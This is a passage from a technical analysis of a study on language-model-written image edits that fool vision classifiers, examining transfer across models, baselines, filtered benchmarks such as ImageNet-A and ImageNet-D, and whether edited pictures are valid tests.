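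On Swin itself, success fell from 89.3% on the original photographs to 36.7% on the new ones. The first percentage appears to be based on 957 photographs that Swin classified correctly at the start, while the second is based on all 21,500 new photographs, including those Swin would have got wrong without an edit.

The original photographs were probably easier too. They appear to come from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which describes one of the defences entered there, notes that the organisers deliberately chose an easy subset of ImageNet. That defence, an Inception-ResNet, misclassified 2.1% of the clean competition pictures, compared with 20.2% of those in the usual ImageNet test.

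If the 1,000 original photographs all belong to the 430 classes, the classes averaged more than two photographs each, so many must have had several successful instructions. Song and colleagues do not say whether they picked one of these, averaged the results or counted a photograph as a success if any instruction worked. The last option would raise R considerably.

### The source hardly matters, but the target does

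The full results form a grid of three sources and eleven targets. The table shows six of the targets.

| Instructions found on | Swin | ConvNeXt | Vision Mamba | MambaVision | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 36.7% | 33.8% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 49.5% | 58.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 36.9% | 34.6% | 40.8% | 32.1% | 50.1% | 57.8% |
| Vision Mamba | 34.9% | 31.5% | 39.4% | 30.7% | 47.3% | 55.6% |

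Within each of the eleven columns, where the target stays the same and the source changes, the error rate varies by at most 3.2 points. Within a row, where the instructions stay the same and the target changes, it varies by 25 to 26 points.

Instructions found on one model did not do unusual damage to that model, as they should have if the search had found weaknesses peculiar to it. Instructions found on ConvNeXt harmed Swin slightly more than Swin's own did (36.9% against 36.7%), and Vision Mamba did worse on the instructions from either of the other source models than on its own.

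This comparison is a little unfair to Vision Mamba, because its instructions were weaker against nearly every model. Predicting each figure as its row average plus its column average, minus the overall average, corrects for this. For Swin's own instructions on Swin, the prediction is 36.6% and the actual figure is 36.7%. The predicted and actual figures are 34.1% and 34.6% for ConvNeXt, and 39.0% and 39.4% for Vision Mamba. Using a model's own instructions therefore gives an advantage of half a point or less. The same formula reproduces all 33 figures in the grid to within 0.6 points.

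Attacks that produce a fixed picture behave differently. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested pixel attacks on 306 pairs of models and found that noise made on VGG networks transferred much better than noise from other sources. In some pairs, noise transferred better in one direction than the other. For example, noise from VGG-16 worked well on Inception-v2, but noise from Inception-v2 worked poorly on VGG-16. In Song and colleagues' image test, MambaVision misclassified 83.8% of the DiffAttack pictures made on ConvNeXt and 52.7% of those made on Vision Mamba.

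Swin failed far more often on the edited pictures from its own search than on the others, so those pictures clearly contained something specific to Swin. That difference disappears on new photographs. The extra difficulty for Swin therefore seems to have come from the original photograph and how the editor happened to render it, not from the sentence.

The rows could also look alike because of how the searches were set up. Song and colleagues switched off random sampling in the language model and used a fixed random seed for the image editor. In the first round of a search, the language model receives only the photograph, its label and an empty record, so it should write the same three instructions whichever classifier is under attack. Since most successful searches were short, some of the instructions listed as found on Swin and those listed as found on ConvNeXt are probably identical.

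The image-transfer results limit how large this overlap can be. The same instruction, photograph and seed should produce the same picture, and a picture that ended both searches must have fooled both models. ConvNeXt misclassified only 47.1% of the pictures found on Swin, so at most about half of the photographs can have the same instruction from both sources. Even if half did, a large own-model advantage among the rest would still appear in the grid at about half its size. The lack of such an advantage is therefore a real result, although independently written instructions would make it more convincing.

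The grid counts against weaknesses peculiar to one model, but it cannot show whether the models share a weakness or the edit hides the subject. Suppose an instruction moves dogs from lawns to snowfields, and every model now calls 30 of 100 dogs wolves, though they are still plain to see, because all the models had relied on the lawn. Now suppose instead that the instruction adds thick fog, and in 30 of the 100 pictures nobody could tell what the animal is. The grid looks the same in both cases. The model used to search for the instruction hardly matters, since any model would have led to the same one, and more capable models cope somewhat better with either change.

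### How many errors were there before the edit

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), an early study of transfer, used only photographs that all five of its models classified correctly, on the grounds that transfer means little for a picture that one of the models already gets wrong. Song and colleagues did not filter the 21,500 photographs this way and do not report the models' errors on them before editing.

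Published accuracies on the full validation set make a rough estimate possible. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* gives accuracies for six of the eleven models, *MambaVision* (2024) for three more, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* for the two adversarially trained networks. The next table compares the clean error rates calculated from these accuracies with the error rates after edits found on Swin.

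| Target model | Error on unedited photographs | Error after the edit | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision | 15.8% | 31.6% | 16 |
| ConvNeXt | 15.9% | 33.8% | 18 |
| Swin | 16.4% | 36.7% | 20 |
| DeiT | 18.0% | 37.5% | 19 |
| ViT-B | 18.9% | 40.3% | 21 |
| Vision Mamba | 19.5% | 40.6% | 21 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet | 20.2% | 49.7% | 30 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 21.5% | 46.6% | 25 |
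| Adversarially trained Inception | 22.0% | 58.0% | 36 |
| Inception-v3 | 22.7% | 53.7% | 31 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 49.5% | 26 |
| Average | 19.5% | 43.4% | 24 |

These figures are approximate because the 430 classes may be easier or harder than the other 570, and Song and colleagues do not identify the exact versions of the models. PyTorch, for example, distributes two versions of ResNet-50, with clean error rates of 23.9% and 19.1%. Using the newer versions of both ResNets would lower the average from 19.5% to 18.8%. Other sources differ only slightly. *Vision Mamba* (2024) reports 19.7% for its own network instead of 19.5%.

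Somewhat less than half of the reported 43.4% could therefore be errors that existed before any edit. Those errors cannot explain the remaining increase of about 24 points, which is still large.

If every class had an instruction and the published accuracy holds, Swin misclassified 16.4 of every 100 photographs before the edit and 36.7 afterwards. Between 20.3 and 36.7 must then have gone from right to wrong, which is 24% to 44% of the photographs that Swin had classified correctly. The lower end is more likely, since a photograph that is hard to classify before an edit such as added snow will usually stay hard after it. The corresponding figure for the original photographs was 89.3%, so a substantial part of the search's success carried over to new photographs, but most of it did not.

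The first six models in the table stay in almost the same order after the edit, and every model's error rate rises by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6. We would see this pattern if the edits made pictures harder in general, but also if all the models shared a weakness that better training reduces along with other errors.

The two Inception networks allow a comparison that the search experiments lacked, because *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports the same clean error, 22.0%, for Inception-v3 with and without adversarial training. After edits found on Swin, the error rate was 58.0% for the adversarially trained version and 53.7% for the ordinary one. The gap was similar in the image-transfer test (62.3% against 57.3%). Training on pixel noise did not protect this network against the edits and may have made it slightly worse. *ImageNet-E* (2023), a benchmark in which software edits an object's background,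 size, position or direction, also found that some adversarially trained models were less robust to such changes than ordinary ones.

### Classes without an instruction

The full search and its reduced versions are harder to compare because a class with no instruction is counted as having no errors. Suppose two versions find instructions that cause errors on 45% of new photographs, but one finds an instruction for 420 of the 430 classes and the other for only 300. Their reported rates would be 44.0% and 31.4%, even though their instructions are equally harmful.

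These invented figures are close to the actual ones for Swin, 43.4% and 31.1%. Song and colleagues do not report how many classes each version covered. If the full search covered all the classes, coverage of 72% would explain the whole gap for Swin, as would 71% for ConvNeXt and 64% for Vision Mamba. The most reduced version succeeded least often on the original photographs, so it must have left more classes without an instruction, unless its failures were in classes where another photograph succeeded.

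The results across targets also fit a difference in coverage, since leaving out classes of average difficulty would lower every target's rate by the same proportion. With Swin as the source, the most reduced version's rate is 68% to 79% of the full version's, depending on the target. With Vision Mamba as the source, it is 61% to 67%. These proportions are only roughly equal across targets, and instructions that were somewhat weaker against every model would produce much the same pattern.

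With Swin as the source, the edit types and the feedback seem to have added nothing that transferred to MambaVision. When edits were not joined, MambaVision's error rate was 25.1% without these additions and 24.7% with them, even though they raised the average over all targets by four points. If the improved version covered more classes, as its higher success rate suggests, its instructions did less harm per class to MambaVision. With ConvNeXt as the source, the same additions raised MambaVision's error rate slightly, from 25.2% to 25.7%. With Vision Mamba, it rose from 20.4% to 25.4%, though wider coverage could account for some of that.

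Joining edits then raised MambaVision's error rate to between 30.7% and 32.1%, depending on the source, and raised every other target's error rate too. Song and colleagues attribute this to the greedy step, which chooses edits that complement each other. But a joined instruction can change the background, the weather and the object's surface at once, and changing three things, even at random, probably makes a picture harder to classify than changing one.

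A fairer comparison of how harmful the instructions are would use only classes for which all versions found an instruction, and would report separately how many classes each version covered. Counting missing classes as zero mixes these two quantities, though it is a reasonable way to measure how useful the program is to an attacker, who gets nothing from a class without an instruction.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

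Wiles and colleagues had built a baseline into their definition of a failure four years earlier. A description z of a picture with label y counts only if

P(wrong | z, y) > P(wrong | y)

Pictures that match the description must cause more errors than ordinary pictures of the same class. For example, a ResNet-50 misclassified 0.48% of plain generated pictures of a fly, and adding "it is on a flower" raised the rate to 4.11%. For crayfish, adding "it is in a net" raised it from 0.93% to 6.31%. The rates are low because the generated pictures are fairly typical, but the comparison shows how much the added words contributed. Prabhu and colleagues likewise reported the change in accuracy after an edit, whereas Song and colleagues reported the total error.

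Four controls would do the same for the instruction-transfer test.

As a control, the editor would process all 21,500 photographs with an instruction to leave them unchanged. If the average error stayed near 19%, re-rendering would be harmless. If it rose to 35%, most of the apparent effect would come from the editor. This control would miss damage that only occurs with a real edit, such as an object losing its shape when its material changes.

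Random plausible edits, written by the language model without access to any scores, could
serve as a baseline here too if they covered all 430 classes and nobody discarded the harmless ones. They would also have to change the pictures as much as the found edits do and include the same proportion of joined edits. Even the most reduced version in Song and colleagues' test is not such a control, because it keeps only instructions that caused an error on an original photograph.

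Existing results do not establish this baseline. In *ImageNet-E*, a small change to the background lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on average, well below the estimated 24 points here. Zhang and colleagues generated pictures of objects with hundreds of backgrounds, textures and materials. Before they selected the hard cases, CLIP classified 94% to 96% of the pictures correctly, compared with 75% on ImageNet. Neither study used the editor or photographs used here, but the results suggest that unusual settings are not automatically difficult, and that found instructions might well lower accuracy more than random ones.

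**Instructions from other classes.** This test would apply the instruction found for rocking chairs to photographs of another class, such as sports cars, if it still makes sense there. If "Place the scene in a snowstorm" harmed both classes equally, that would suggest the snowstorm itself is the cause, either because all models handle snow badly or because snow hides objects. An instruction that harms only its own class would suggest that models associate the object with its usual surroundings. The flower in Wiles and colleagues' example is of this second kind. It made the network answer "bee" about 500 times as often for a fly, and there is no reason to expect the same for a crayfish.

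To count harmful flips separately, Song and colleagues would only need each model's predictions on the 21,500 originals, since they already have the edited pictures. An exact count would then replace the estimate from published accuracies. Counts by class would also show how evenly the harm is spread.

The table shows what the first three controls should find if a single explanation accounts for most of the increase.

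| Control | Models share a weakness to particular changes | The edits make pictures hard for anyone | The editor damages whatever it processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit that changes nothing | Error near the clean rate | Error near the clean rate | Error close to that of the found instructions |
| Random edits of equal size | Much less harm than the found instructions | Similar harm | Similar harm |
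| Instructions from other classes | Less harm if the weakness depends on an object's usual setting | Similar harm if the edit hides the object equally well | Similar harm |

The random edits are the most informative of these, though "equal size" is hard to define. Dense fog and a new lawn can have the same similarity score, even though only the fog hides the object. If the found instructions still did much more harm than random edits with matching similarity scores, people would have to label the same pictures to check that the found instructions did not simply hide more of the object.

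It would be useful to repeat the test with a different image editor. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) did something similar with image generators, which make a picture from a description alone. It tested 50 harmful descriptions found with Midjourney and 50 found with Stable Diffusion on seven generators, and the resulting pictures still caused errors. Wiles and colleagues looked for real photographs. Their network labelled none of 30 search results for "fly" as "bee", but it gave that label to two of 30 results for "fly on flower". For crayfish, adding the net to the search raised the number labelled "chainlink fence" from none to four. These numbers are too small to estimate a rate, but they don't depend on a generator. Song and colleagues could run the same check with photographs of real snowstorms for the classes whose instructions mention snow.

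## How selecting for failures changes the numbers

A classifier with an attack success rate near 90% might still correctly handle the great majority of edits to background, weather and material. An attack succeeds on a photograph if the search finds a single edit that causes an error, no matter how many other edits did no harm. A similar effect arises when researchers build a test set from pictures that models have misclassified.

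### Many attempts on one photograph

Suppose each plausible edit has a probability p of fooling the classifier, and the attempts are independent of one another. The classifier then gets all n edited pictures right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one edit fools it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a single edit succeeds with probability p = 5%, the chance of at least one success is about 40% with ten edits and about 90% with 45. Two people could therefore test the same classifier with the same kind of edit and report very different numbers. Leaving aside photographs that the classifier got wrong at the start, someone who made one random edit to each photograph would report an accuracy of 95%, while someone who made up to 45 edits to each would report an attack success rate of about 90%.

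Song and colleagues allowed up to 100 queries per photograph, so an even smaller p could produce a high success rate. Their search succeeded on 89.3% of photographs with Swin, and a p of 2.2% would be enough to produce that rate.

However, the number of queries does not fit this simple account. If p were 2.2%, successful searches would take 33 queries on average, but those on Swin took only 12.8. That average implies a p of about 7.8%, at which only about one photograph in 3,500 would survive 100 attempts. Swin seems to have classified 957 photographs correctly at the start, so fewer than one would be expected to survive, but about 102 did.

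The likely reason is that photographs differ greatly in how easily they break. The table compares four invented cases with the actual search.

| Case | Fooled within 100 attempts | Average attempts when successful | Single edits that fool the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every photograph has p = 2.2% | 89% | 33 | 2% |
| Every photograph has p = 7.8% | Over 99.9% | 13 | 8% |
| 89 in 100 have p = 7.8%, the rest never fail | 89% | 13 | 7% |
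| 55 in 100 have p = 25%, 35 have p = 3.3%, the rest never fail | 89% | 13 | 15% |
| Actual search on Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 | Unknown |

Both mixed cases match the success rate and query count of the search on Swin, yet one random edit per photograph would lower accuracy by 7 points in the first and 15 points in the second. The average effect of an edit therefore cannot be determined from those two figures alone.

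The attempts were not really independent, because the language model received feedback. If this feedback had only made later edits more harmful, even fewer photographs would have survived. But the language model also had to keep refining whichever edit came closest, so its later edits to a photograph that kept surviving may have been very similar. A hundred similar edits give the search fewer distinct chances to succeed than a hundred different ones, which could explain some of the survivors.

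Song and colleagues could estimate the average effect of an edit from their existing records. The language model writes the first edit in each search before it receives any scores, so the share of first edits that led Swin to misclassify an image would show how often edits cause errors when they aren't selected for failure.

### ImageNet-D: rare failures that many models share

ImageNet-D, a set of generated pictures that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, shows how much selection can change a score. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to combine each of 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. The results included a backpack in a wheat field, a knitted backpack and a leather backpack. CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, correctly labelled 95.8% of the pictures with varied backgrounds, 94.0% with varied textures and 93.8% with varied materials.

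Zhang and colleagues then kept only the pictures that four chosen models had all misclassified. Three of the four were versions of CLIP, including ViT-L/14 itself, and the other was an ordinary ResNet-50. Graduate students and then 679 online workers checked the pictures, and 4,835 remained. Another experiment used 111,098 generated pictures that the chosen models had labelled correctly. If those came from the same pool, ImageNet-D makes up at most about 4% of that pool.

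Models that had played no part in the selection also did badly on these pictures.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 21.9% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.5% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 9.3% |
| LLaVA (two options) | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 (two options) | 88.8% | 72.0% |

This is good evidence that different models share some rare failures. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 pictures, the four chosen models all fail on 400, and a fifth model fails on 600. If the fifth model's errors were unrelated to the others', about 24 of them would fall among the 400, and it would score 94% there, the same as on the whole pool. If 312 of its errors fall among the 400, it scores only 22% there, but still 94% on the whole pool.

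Zhang and colleagues also varied how many models they used to select pictures, from one to eight. The more models a picture had to fool, the worse the models not used for selection did, although the decline slowed after four. This makes sense if some pictures fool one model because of its own quirks, and each added model filters out more of those pictures.

Selection alone can produce a fall in accuracy this large. When Zhang and colleagues selected unaltered ImageNet photographs in the same way, those photographs were even harder than ImageNet-D for all three models tested on both. Before selection, the large CLIP model correctly classified about 19 out of 20 pictures with an unusual background, texture or material. ImageNet-D therefore does not show that these features usually cause failure.

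Backgrounds account for 3,764 of the 4,835 pictures in ImageNet-D, or 78%, but they also account for 86% of the settings that Zhang and colleagues tried. Their large share therefore doesn't show that they are the most harmful kind of change. The final set contains about 8 pictures for each background, 11 for each texture and 18 for each material. If Zhang and colleagues generated equally many pictures for every setting, changes of material led to shared failures most often.

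Three of the four chosen models were versions of CLIP, so the selection probably favoured pictures that are especially hard for other CLIP models. LLaVA is also closely related to CLIP, since it uses CLIP ViT-L/14 to process images. But this can't fully explain the low scores, because ViT-L/16, which is not a CLIP model, had one of the lowest.

Networks trained only on photographs may have struggled with generated pictures even before the selection. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on the full pool only for CLIP ViT-L/14, so for the other models we can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of unfamiliar pictures. Unfamiliarity is a plausible part of the problem, because when they gave a small network, ResNet-18, further training that included easy generated pictures, its score on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%.

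The chat models' scores are not comparable with the others, because these models again chose between only two labels, the correct one and the wrong one that CLIP ViT-L/14 had rated highest. LLaVA's 49.7% is no better than guessing, even though it is more than twice the score of CLIP ViT-B/16. On pictures with unusual materials, LLaVA scored 36.3%, so it chose CLIP's wrong label more often than the correct one. Its reliance on the same image encoder may explain this.

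### ImageNet-A: photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues had earlier selected failures from real photographs. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the nature website iNaturalist and other sites, and ran ten crops of each picture through two versions of ResNet-50. They discarded a picture if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, could appear, and chose clear pictures by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs.

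For ImageNet-A's dragonfly class, the researchers downloaded 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the researchers chose 80 of these, about one in a thousand of the photographs they had downloaded. With more time they could have chosen hundreds more, but only 11% of the downloaded photographs passed even the first filter.

Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. On the ImageNet-A images, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, and DenseNet-121, a convolutional network of a different design, scored about 2%. The larger ResNet-152 reached 6.1% and the transformer DeiT-base 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students labelled about 90% of the images correctly. They concluded that vision models have shared weaknesses.

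Accuracy on ImageNet-A is now far higher. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% for its largest model, slightly above the estimate for people. The best of several smaller models in *IronViT* (2026) scores 90.2%. The first five rows in the table come from *Perception Encoder* and the last three from *IronViT*.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B/16 | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| SigLIP2-B/16 | 78.2% | 55.0% |
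| Perception Encoder, smallest | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| SigLIP2-g | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| C-RADIOv4 | 81.1% | 80.9% |
| SigLIP2-So400M | 83.8% | 85.6% |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 83.6% | 90.2% |

All of these models match pictures with written class names. Most learned to do so from billions of pictures and captions. Since the ImageNet-A photographs come from public websites, some may have been in the training data, though this is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

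ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of which are hard to tell apart. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the 200 classes in ImageNet-A so that any confusion between them would be a glaring mistake. Because of this difference, the fact that some models now score higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet doesn't mean the difficult photographs have become easier than ordinary ones.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) still uses ImageNet-A to test CLIP, BLIP2 and SigLIP2. The dataset can still distinguish between weaker models, but the best ones now classify nearly all of its photographs correctly. ResNet-50 really did share failures with other models of its time, but later models have mostly overcome them.

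### The dispute over filtered test sets

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argued in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that a test set built from one model's failures may be hard mainly for the models that existed when it was built. They tested 204 models. On ImageNet-A, models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among the most accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

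The filter itself can produce this bend. It removes the photographs that ResNet-50 can classify, which include most of those that weaker models would have got right. Somewhat better models can classify some of the photographs that ResNet-50 narrowly missed, so scores rise quickly from almost zero as models improve beyond ResNet-50.

Taori and colleagues found that models initially lost less accuracy on unfiltered test sets than on filtered ones, but that later models closed the gap more slowly. The results in *Perception Encoder* fit this pattern. Between SigLIP-B/16 and the largest Perception Encoder, accuracy rose by 47.5 points on the filtered ImageNet-A but by only 10.7 points on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected to resemble the original ImageNet test. A very low score on a filtered set is therefore a poor way to predict how long the problem will last.

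Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language research. Swag, a test of commonsense reasoning, also used a filter to remove easy questions. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new language model called BERT scored 86%.

Another objection is that filtering with one model disproportionately lowers the scores of related models. The best evidence comes from language tasks. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four test sets with each of 18 language models in turn. For each filter model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the text and removed the questions that most of these classifiers answered correctly. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

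Models that started from the same pretrained network as the filter usually fell several places in the ranking. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter, especially when the filter was strong. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% with the strongest filter. When all scores are that close together, small chance differences can reorder the ranking, so the filter's bias against models that share its pretrained network is not the only cause of the changes.

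Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. The same can happen with images. If 20 pictures out of 1,000 have the wrong label and a classifier makes 50 real mistakes on the others, a filter that keeps everything the classifier seems to get wrong keeps all 70. The share of wrong labels rises from 2% in the original collection to 29% in the filtered one. The manual checks on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D are therefore essential, though they can only remove the problems the checkers notice.

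Defenders of filtered sets reply that ordinary test sets are misleadingly easy. ImageNet photographs tend to be simple close-ups, and a model can recognise a cow from the green pasture around it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that filtering removes many photographs that models can classify using such shortcuts. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) adds that failures on filtered sets matter in practice because the photographs are natural and unaltered.

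The defenders' best evidence is that models with no part in the filtering also failed. On ImageNet-A, even DeiT-base got more than 70% of the photographs wrong. Errors do not always carry over between models, though. Hendrycks and colleagues note that BERT's errors on one filtered language test did not reliably carry over to GPT-1, a weaker model. Phang and colleagues did find that filtering made the language tests harder for nearly all models, and they still consider filtered sets a workable approach.

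These replies support using filtered sets to find failures that many models share, but they give much weaker support for close comparisons between models. On ImageNet-A, for example, the transformer DeiT-small scored 19.0% and Res2Net-50, a ResNet variant of similar size, scored 14.6%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that DeiT's training method may explain the difference. Res2Net-50 may instead have scored lower because it is more closely related to the model used as the filter. Repeating the selection with a transformer as the filter would help decide between these explanations.

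Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models. This should reduce the penalty for any one model family, but it would still favour examples with disputed labels. ImageNet-D follows this advice only partly, because three of its four filter models belong to the same family.

Song and colleagues' image-transfer test has much the same limitation as ImageNet-A, because the source model had already misclassified about nine in ten of its edited pictures. Their instruction-transfer test is better in this respect. They chose the instructions because they had caused failures, but counted the results on all 21,500 new photographs, including those the models still classified correctly after the edit.

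## Whether edited images are valid tests

The search and the transfer tests both use edited pictures in place of photographs of the same object in snow, on a beach or in another material. An edited picture can fail as a substitute in several ways, and the word "natural" tends to lump them together. The table separates four questions.

| Question | A picture with this problem |
|---|---|
| Does it still show the object in its label? | A boat that realistic fog hides completely |
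| Does it look unedited? | A recognisable boat with a visible seam around the hull |
| Could the scene occur? | A flawless picture of a boat on the Moon |
| Does failure on it predict failure on real photographs? | A convincing snow scene in which the editor's pixel texture, and not the snow, misleads the classifier |

The claim of reuse depends most directly on whether each edited picture still matches its label, because a changed prediction is not a harmful flip if the edit removed the object. The pictures don't have to look unedited or show likely scenes, since even a crude collage can show that a classifier relies on the background. But Song and colleagues claim a weakness to natural changes, so failures on edited pictures must also predict failures on real photographs. Every picture in their transfer tests came from the same editor, so if that editor leaves traces that confuse classifiers,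 the traces could cause failures that look like a shared weakness to snow.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is a method for testing altered pictures on people that measures label and appearance separately. Let h(x) be the label people most often give picture x, f the classifier, and x′ the altered picture. An attack succeeds if h(x′) = h(x), f(x′) ≠ h(x′), and people's average rating of how edited the altered pictures look is within a set margin of that for ordinary pictures. The definition also assumes that the original has exactly one correct label and that the classifier gave it. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by leaving the picture unchanged, or by moving the classifier from one valid label to another. The instruction-transfer test includes photographs that break both assumptions.

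### Whether the object is still there

During the search, Song and colleagues rely on the language model that writes the edit instructions to judge whether an edited image still shows the labelled object. Because the model is also given the original photograph, it may accept a vague shape as a rocking chair. Asking people to name the object from the edited image alone would be a stricter test, but Song and colleagues report no study with people. They describe no label check for the 21,500 photographs in the instruction-transfer test.

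Some edited images may be out-of-class, meaning they no longer show the object in their label. If a share s of the edited images are out-of-class and models misclassify all of them, the error rate rises by about s × (1 − e), where e is the clean error rate. Participants in Prabhu and colleagues' small study found the original label implausible for 5% of edited images. With the average clean error rate of about 19.5%, that share would add about 4 percentage points. The share would have to be about 30% to explain the whole estimated increase of 24 points.

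Shares that high do occur with strong changes. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated pictures with adjustable amounts of snow, fog, cartoon style and eleven other changes. To find when the object disappears, they checked about 18,000 pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with varying amounts of snow or cartoon style. Automatic checks accepted the easy pictures, and two people looked at each of the remaining 2,700. In a separate check, people judged whether they could clearly see the intended change.

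| Strength of the change | Pictures that clearly show the class | Pictures that clearly show the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 49% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 76% |
| 2.5 | 71% | 84% |

These percentages do not apply to Song and colleagues' edits, because half of the pictures in the middle column are cartoons and the generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, is much older than FLUX.2. The same trade-off probably does apply, with stronger changes more likely to appear in the picture but also more likely to destroy the object. A search that keeps whatever raises the attack score will tend to favour strong changes, because destroying the object is an easy way to raise the score.

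### What an automatic filter removes

Checking tens of thousands of images by hand is slow, so researchers often use CLIP to measure how well each image matches a phrase such as "a picture of a fox" and discard the poor matches. Dünkel and colleagues tested such a filter against their hand-labelled images. It removed 90% of the out-of-class images but also 36% of the valid ones.

Their own filter combines four measures. Two compare the edited image with a phrase, one naming only the class and the other naming both the class and the change. The other two use CLIP and DINOv2 to compare the edited image with the original. The filter discards an image if at least two measures indicate a problem. It caught 88% of the out-of-class images and removed only 12% of the valid ones.

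The next table applies these rates to 1,000 pictures, assuming that 50 of them are out-of-class. That assumption is consistent with the overall accuracies that Dünkel and colleagues report for the two filters, 65% and 88%.

| | CLIP filter | Combined filter |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-class images removed | 45 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Valid pictures removed | 342 of 950 | 114 of 950 |
| Pictures left | 613 | 842 |
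| Out-of-class images left | 5 | 6 |

Both filters leave a set in which fewer than 1% of the pictures are out-of-class, but they discard different numbers of valid pictures, and those pictures are not a random sample. Dünkel and colleagues found that the CLIP filter removed more of the hard ones, which made ResNet-50's loss of accuracy look smaller than it was on the hand-labelled pictures. Without a filter, the loss looked larger.

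If CLIP often fails to recognise dogs in snow, a CLIP filter discards images of snowy dogs that other classifiers also fail on. The results would then understate any weakness that CLIP shares with the tested models. Dünkel and colleagues excluded models trained on ImageNet from their filter to reduce this kind of bias, though no filter built from vision models can rule it out. People also checked 300 random images from the finished benchmark and found three that were out-of-class. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%.

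The DINOv2 similarity score that Song and colleagues report cannot replace such a filter, because it is an average and does not identify individual pictures that lost their object. A new background also lowers the score without changing the label.

### What the generator changes by itself

An image generator can make pictures harder to classify even when the prompt doesn't ask for a change such as snow. Dünkel and colleagues generated plain pictures of 100 ImageNet classes in two ways. With a standard phrase as the prompt, ResNet-50 classified 68% of them correctly. They then used ImageNet photographs to teach the generator a new "word" for each class, so that its pictures would look more like ImageNet, and ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 74%. This 6-point difference is about as large as the loss Prabhu and colleagues measured for ResNet-50 after actual edits (5.8 points), though they tested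 different classes.

An image editor starts from a real photograph, so it should do less damage, and Prabhu and colleagues found almost none in their control. The editor in Song and colleagues' test still needs such a control, because its pictures could mislead classifiers even if they look convincing.

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that edited images are valid tests in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*. They trained classifiers only on pictures from thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025, then tested them on real photographs. Newer generators followed prompts better, but classifiers trained on their pictures did worse when the prompt was just the class name.

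To find out why training on generated pictures puts classifiers at a disadvantage, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained one classifier on depth maps, which keep an object's shape but remove its texture. They limited another to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which contain texture but almost no shape. The disadvantage was much smaller for the classifier that used shape. Generators therefore seem to reproduce shape better than fine texture, and a classifier may react to texture that people overlook. This is indirect evidence about edited test pictures, because the generators made whole pictures from text and the experiment used those pictures for training.

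Adamkiewicz and colleagues also distinguish the realism of a single picture from that of a collection. Every picture may pass for a photograph while the collection covers only a narrow, attractive range of views, which could make a test too easy. For example, CLIP did better on Zhang and colleagues' generated pictures than on ImageNet photographs before the hard cases were selected. A generator can therefore make a test too easy or too hard, and only a control with the same generator and classes can show which.

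### Photographs with several right answers

Many ImageNet photographs have no single correct label even before anyone edits them. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabeled the whole validation set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed no object from any ImageNet class. One photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt. Another is labeled "pier" but shows a suspension bridge.

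The share of photographs with several labels depends on how the annotators work. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, then only those that stand out at first sight, because the labels for tiny objects depended on how hard each annotator looked. Kisel and colleagues had earlier estimated the share at 15% to 21%, but *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the ImageNet classes, reports roughly 40%. It also reports that about 5% of photographs show no ImageNet class.

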